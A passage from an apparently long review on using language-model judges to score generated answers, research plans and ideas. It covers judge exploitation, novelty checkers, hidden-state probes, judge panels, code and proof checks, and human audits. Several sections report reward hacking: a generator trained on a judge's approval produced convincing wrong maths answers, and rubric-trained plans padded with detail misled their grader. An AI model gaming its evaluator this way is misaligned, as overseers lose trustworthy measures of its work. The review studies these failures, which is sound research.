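### Training a generator on a judge's scores

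The effect of training is easiest to measure where answers are right or wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, and a copy of it judged the answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the first model to produce answers that the judge accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the two did not widen.

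The wrong answers also fooled other judges. When judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. A preference for longer answers can't explain this, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average. Zhou found similar gaps without any training, when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers to programming and competition maths problems.

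The setting of these experiments encouraged exploitation, because Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right about 80% of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 points.

Research ideas have no answer key, so people have to check for the same problem. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers. A copy of the model from before training graded each plan against ten requirements that another model had extracted from the paper. The reward was the share of requirements that the plan met. Early runs produced longer and longer plans, so the researchers limited each plan to 750 words.

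Twenty-five experts then compared plans the model wrote before and after training for 100 machine-learning goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can improve work in ways people recognise. But the experts considered the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, and clearer in 44%.

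The grader had not detected the loss of feasibility. As training continued, it rated the plans as more and more economical, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that was not used in the training, rated them as less and less so. After about 120 steps, the two models' overall scores also began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect misled the grader. They therefore used the model from step 100, so the experts saw no plans from after the divergence.

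In Goel and colleagues' study, the scientists who set the goals decided whether they were interesting, so the grader did not have to. *Debate as Reward* (2026) comes closer to testing that judgement, because it trains a model to produce research ideas that are novel, among other qualities. One of its judges made up its own idea, compared it with the reference abstract, found a strong match and gave full marks. The researchers tried more than fifty judging prompts and checked the judge against 177 examples labelled by experts. A reward can therefore be wrong because the judge did the wrong task, not only because it has poor taste.

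Human authors who know an automated reviewer will assess their paper can also deliberately exploit the reviewer's errors by writing for it instead of for readers.

### What might limit exploitation

An open-ended search may select less strongly on its judge's scores than these experiments did. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, picking the best of 10 artifacts instead of the best of 1,000 reduces the winner's expected overestimate from 5.8 to 2.8, but it also reduces the winner's expected worth from 1.4 to 0.7. Weaker selection is clearly better only when rare, large errors would otherwise decide the winner.

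Yang and Shi also report a case in which mild selection helped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 30 claims and was then instructed to keep 10 that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Of the selected claims, 83% were true, compared with 79% when it wrote 10 directly. Other models also expected fewer of the selected claims to be true. But the researchers had developed the selection rule using the tables of true results, and they confirmed the gain with only one generator on one set of tables. The gain also depended on a few recurring claims. The result is evidence that a model can select well in a single round using a rule developed with the true results, but not that it can safely select for thousands of rounds.

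The share of bad work also limits exploitation. If a judge accepts a share p of all answers and a share a of them is correct, Zhou notes that

p − a ≤ 1 − a,

because p cannot exceed 1. A generator that is right 80% of the time can mislead its judge by at most 20 percentage points, while one that is right 20% of the time can mislead it by up to 80. If good proposals become rarer as a search moves into unfamiliar territory, as happened with AM, the room for exploitation grows.

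An overrated artifact may also limit how far a search exploits its judge's errors, because each new artifact has to beat the inflated score, and a small lucky error is no longer enough. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while a model without this effect predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in", though they did not isolate it as the cause. It could also block real improvements. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably produce better final results than keeping whatever scored higher.

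The archive can preserve a judge's errors or help correct them. In an archive that keeps the highest-scored artifact in each bin, one lucky score can keep a better artifact out, as *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains for simulated robots. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports an example in which archived solutions did worse when re-examined than their recorded scores suggested. The method in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) instead keeps several solutions in each bin and uses earlier results to estimate the current ones' value. This made the archive more stable without repeated testing, but only for random noise of the same size everywhere. A model judge's errors, however, may well be larger on unfamiliar artifacts, and similar artifacts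 may share them.

A growing archive could also stop an exploit from working. If the judge compares each proposal with similar archived artifacts, the tenth copy of an overrated form should look less novel than the first, but only if the judge recognises the copies. In the Picbreeder replication, uninterpretable patterns accumulated even though the model saw a sample of the archive at the start of each session. Nobody has tested how much faster they would have accumulated without that sample.

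## What makes a judge more reliable on unfamiliar work?

A judge may overrate an artifact because it lacks information about earlier work, reasons well but assigns the wrong score, or has the same preferences as other models trained on similar text. These errors need different remedies, and some show up only in a check that doesn't rely on a model's opinion.

### Looking up earlier work

A judge that lacks knowledge can search for it. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a checker that does this in three steps. First, a language model turns the idea into keywords and likely titles, which the checker uses to search Semantic Scholar. Because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, the checker also looks for passages that resemble the full text of the idea. Second, it uses embeddings to keep the 100 closest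 papers, and a model ranks them by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. Third, GPT-4o takes the idea, the ten top-ranked papers and 15 expert-labelled examples as input, classifies the idea as novel or not novel, and explains why.

The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A unique combination of these, or a new field of application, also counts. One paper that matches the idea in every respect is enough to show that it is old, but if there is no such match, even a trivial difference makes the idea novel. An old method with a new way of measuring the result would pass, and so might many of the ball-kicking tasks. The definition ignores whether an idea is worthwhile, so even a perfect search of the literature would not be enough for a program to choose which new ideas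 to keep.

On 32 test ideas, the checker agreed with the experts' labels 81% of the time (kappa 0.59). The experts were two of the researchers, and they had reached a kappa of 0.68 with each other. A prompt from Si and colleagues' 2024 study scored 78% when given the same ten papers, a difference of one idea. The experts had also labelled the examples in the checker's prompt, which may have given it an advantage.

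Another test varied the search on 58 ideas, all of them old. The full checker recognised 90% of them as old. This fell to 14% when the ranking model ranked papers by general relevance instead of by matches in purpose, mechanism and so on, even though about eight of the ten papers stayed the same. Missing one or two papers can apparently reverse a verdict. But the test included no new ideas, so a checker that called everything old would have scored 100%.

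Sternlicht and colleagues later ran the checker with newer models on their conference ideas, and their cheapest simple prompt beat it by at least 8 points of macro-F1. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of novelty, because they tested whether an idea was novel enough for a leading conference, while the checker counts any difference as novel.

A novelty check can also reject ideas that are new, and the audits of the AI Scientist could not measure how often this happens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate it in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They disguised 95 recent papers as new proposals, in four versions each, and gave every check a pool of about 20 papers that included the original. A good check should reject the proposal while the original is in the pool and accept it once the original is removed. They also had a model write ideas based on earlier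 papers, and kept 400 that contained a contribution missing from the earlier literature in the pool but later published by researchers.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected after removal of the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from Si and colleagues' 2024 study | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96% |
| First AI Scientist | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent, another idea generator | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
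| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The filter in the top row rejected every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else. A search that relied on it would have lost almost all the ideas that researchers later pursued.

ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims and looks up the most similar earlier claims of the same type. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 to 1. If e₁ is the highest rating, e₂ the next highest and so on, then

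coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …),

and the claim's novelty is 1 − coverage. One perfect match among ten otherwise unrelated claims gives a coverage of only about 0.5, although one match is enough to make a claim old. A stronger model therefore has the last word, after reading the matches themselves. When it read only the nearest abstracts, it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas instead of 1.5%.

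Judging claims separately also suits an open-ended search, where most artifacts build on something old. Liu and colleagues added one known contribution to each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov still passed 91 of them, while CoI-Agent passed 76.

ClaimNov doesn't seem to measure worth. In a set of ICLR papers that each had one contribution a reviewer had called old, it rejected 3% of the papers the conference had accepted and 3% of those the conference had turned down.

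Both studies used research ideas written in ordinary English. The disguised papers appeared after the judge's training data ended, but they were otherwise familiar. A model also labeled which ideas researchers had later published. The pools were too small to show whether a check can find the right paper among millions. When judging a simulated creature or a task that a search has just generated, a judge may have no literature to consult except the archive.

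### Correcting the score

A judge can have the relevant facts and still give the wrong score. On RINoBench, models listed most of the reviewers' arguments but usually gave scores of 3 or 4 out of 5. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) found much the same pattern in six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They suspected that a model's internal state contains more information about an idea's novelty than its final score does.

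Their method has the model reason about the idea and related papers, using verbal descriptions of the five levels of novelty without numbers. When the model finishes reasoning, the program pauses it and records its hidden state, the list of numbers that the network's last layer has just computed. A small classifier, trained on ideas with human ratings, turns this list h into a probability for each level k. In its standard form, the classifier computes

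P(k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / [exp(w₁ · h + b₁) + … + exp(w₅ · h + b₅)],

where training sets the weights w and b. The most probable level becomes the score. The program then adds the description of that level to the model's text, and the model goes on to write an explanation that takes it into account.

Across nine open models, macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2. These scores were on average 22.3% higher in relative terms, or about four points, than the best alternative for each model. The alternatives included training the model itself on the human ratings. Random answers would score about 18.5.

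The method did make better use of the ends of the scale. Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 18 for the lowest level and 25 for the highest, while five of the six models from the large companies scored zero on both. But the three Qwen models still identified none of the ideas at the lowest level. The method's scores were also off by 1.0 to 1.1 points on average, no better than ordinary prompting and worse than answering 3 every time. Schopf and colleagues point out that average error rewards a judge for staying in the middle, but scoring a 2 as a 5 also harms a search that ranks ideas by score.

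It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes. Reading the hidden state at the first word of the reasoning already gave an average macro-F1 of 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the last word. The researchers made this comparison on the same test ideas and used it to justify reading the state at the end, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

All of these ideas came from machine-learning papers submitted in 2022 and 2023, so the test involved little that was unfamiliar. A strange artifact could produce a hidden state unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier would still choose a level, perhaps with high confidence, as AlexNet did with the fooling pictures. Developers would need human ratings of unfamiliar artifacts to check whether the classifier judges them reliably. They would also need access to the model's internal states, which companies usually don't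 give.

### Asking several judges

A panel can correct a judge's errors only if its members make different ones. Suppose that each of n judges has errors with standard deviation e, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The error of their average score then has standard deviation

e · √(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If r is 0.5, even an infinitely large panel reduces the error by only 29%. The table applies this to the earlier example of a search that keeps the best of 1,000 unfamiliar artifacts, with e = 2.

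| Judges | Correlation of errors | Error of the average | Winner's expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Asking one model several times doesn't remove its systematic errors, because the model repeats them. In their test on single ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues normally used the majority of three answers as the verdict. Using one answer instead changed macro-F1 by −4.7 to +2.0 points.

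Different models make some different errors. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warnings from their prompt, GPT-5.4 became more accurate on single human ideas and Claude Opus 4.6 became less accurate. But models also share errors, which averaging their judgments will not remove. Gemini and DeepSeek both leaned towards generated research questions when the experts leaned the other way, and nearly all of Chae and colleagues' judges gave Kimi's story elements high scores. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. If the judges were independent, each would have to accept about 82% of wrong answers to produce that figure.

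Requiring unanimity has a cost too. If three independent judges each approve 80% of good unfamiliar artifacts, all three will approve only 51%.

Most of these panels judged familiar material. Nguyen and colleagues' three classifiers judged an unfamiliar medium, and the search found pictures that raised their average confidence. Prompted personas are an easier way to vary taste, but in the Picbreeder replication, which used the same medium, they added uninterpretable patterns as well as variety. A persona changes what the model looks for, but the same network still processes the pictures.

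### Carrying out the idea

A more direct check is to try the idea. Si and colleagues had researchers carry out 19 human and 24 AI-generated ideas, and compared reviewers' scores for each idea before and after it was carried out. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Generated ideas, before | Generated ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
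| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The generated ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work, while those who saw the finished project could point to weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Even the novelty scores of generated ideas fell by a point, although carrying out an idea doesn't make it less novel. Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. In six projects, all from generated ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving those six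 out did not change the conclusions.

This check is too expensive for most artifacts. Each idea cost about $2,900 to test, excluding computing. That paid for an average of 103 hours of work at $20 an hour, a $600 bonus, and four or five reviews at $50 each. The ideas were also close to familiar work, since they all concerned new ways of prompting language models and had to be feasible within three months.

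### Running code and checking proofs

A check takes much less effort if a program can do it. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and high-scoring versions guide the next proposals. Si and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve has found more efficient ways to multiply matrices. Counting the multiplications is just as accurate for a bizarre algorithm as for a conventional one, so this check still works far from a model's training data.

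However, people had already decided what was worth looking for when they chose the problem and the score. A score can also have loopholes, as did the rules that EURISKO exploited, and it may undervalue a stepping stone that performs badly at first.

Formal proof is an even stricter check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, and *New Math from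 OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three had such a proof.

A proof checker applies the same rules to every concept, however new. But it checks only the statement in the code, and someone still has to confirm that it matches the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with code in the proof language Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen found that the code and the paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

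A correct proof does not settle whether the result is interesting, and mathematicians' reactions varied. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It does not claim to prove the conjecture, but Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as writing that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

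Other critics questioned what such results lead to. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, argued in a lecture three days after the October release that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. In the terms of open-ended search, these critics doubt that a correct answer is always a good stepping stone.

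These are early reactions from a few prominent people, not a systematic assessment. They also concern problems that mathematicians had already found interesting, some for generations. The release therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise which new questions are worth asking.

### Auditing the judge with people

Where no program can score the artifacts, developers can have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts at regular intervals. A sample from the whole archive would contain mostly early artifacts and could miss a recent decline in the judge's reliability. The audit should include recent artifacts, artifacts far from the starting material, and the highest-scored ones, which the judge is most likely to have overrated. Embedding distance can miss some kinds of difference, so the number of generations since the start is a useful second measure. The audit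 also needs some rejected artifacts, to detect whether the judge is discarding work that could have led to something interesting later.

Suppose that the judge agreed with people on 85% of artifacts at the start, and that developers want to know whether agreement has fallen to 70%. If p and q are the two rates, each audit needs about

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

verdicts. The factor 7.85 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

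| Agreement falls from 85% to | Verdicts needed in each audit |
|---|---|
| 80% | 903 |
| 75% | 248 |
| 70% | 118 |
| 60% | 47 |

If a very large early audit has already established the 85%, a later audit needs only about 53 verdicts to detect a fall to 70%. These numbers apply to each group separately, so checking recent, distant and highest-scored artifacts with 118 verdicts each takes 354. Developers should compare each group with a similar one from earlier in the run. The professor who checked 30 pairs of ideas for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about five hours. At that pace, 118 pairs would take about 20 hours and 354 would take 59.

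Agreement between a judge and experts can fall on unfamiliar work because the experts are less accurate there, even if the judge is not. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on all artifacts, while experts are right 94% of the time on familiar artifacts and 75% on unfamiliar ones. If their errors are independent, agreement will fall from about 85% to 70%. Having two experts judge each artifact would reveal the problem, because their agreement with each other would fall from about 89% to 63%.

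None of the studies described here tested regular audits by independent experts during a long search. Lenat came closest when he regularly inspected EURISKO's results. The material was unfamiliar to everyone, but he was the only auditor and had his own taste, and he reports no comparable run without the inspections.
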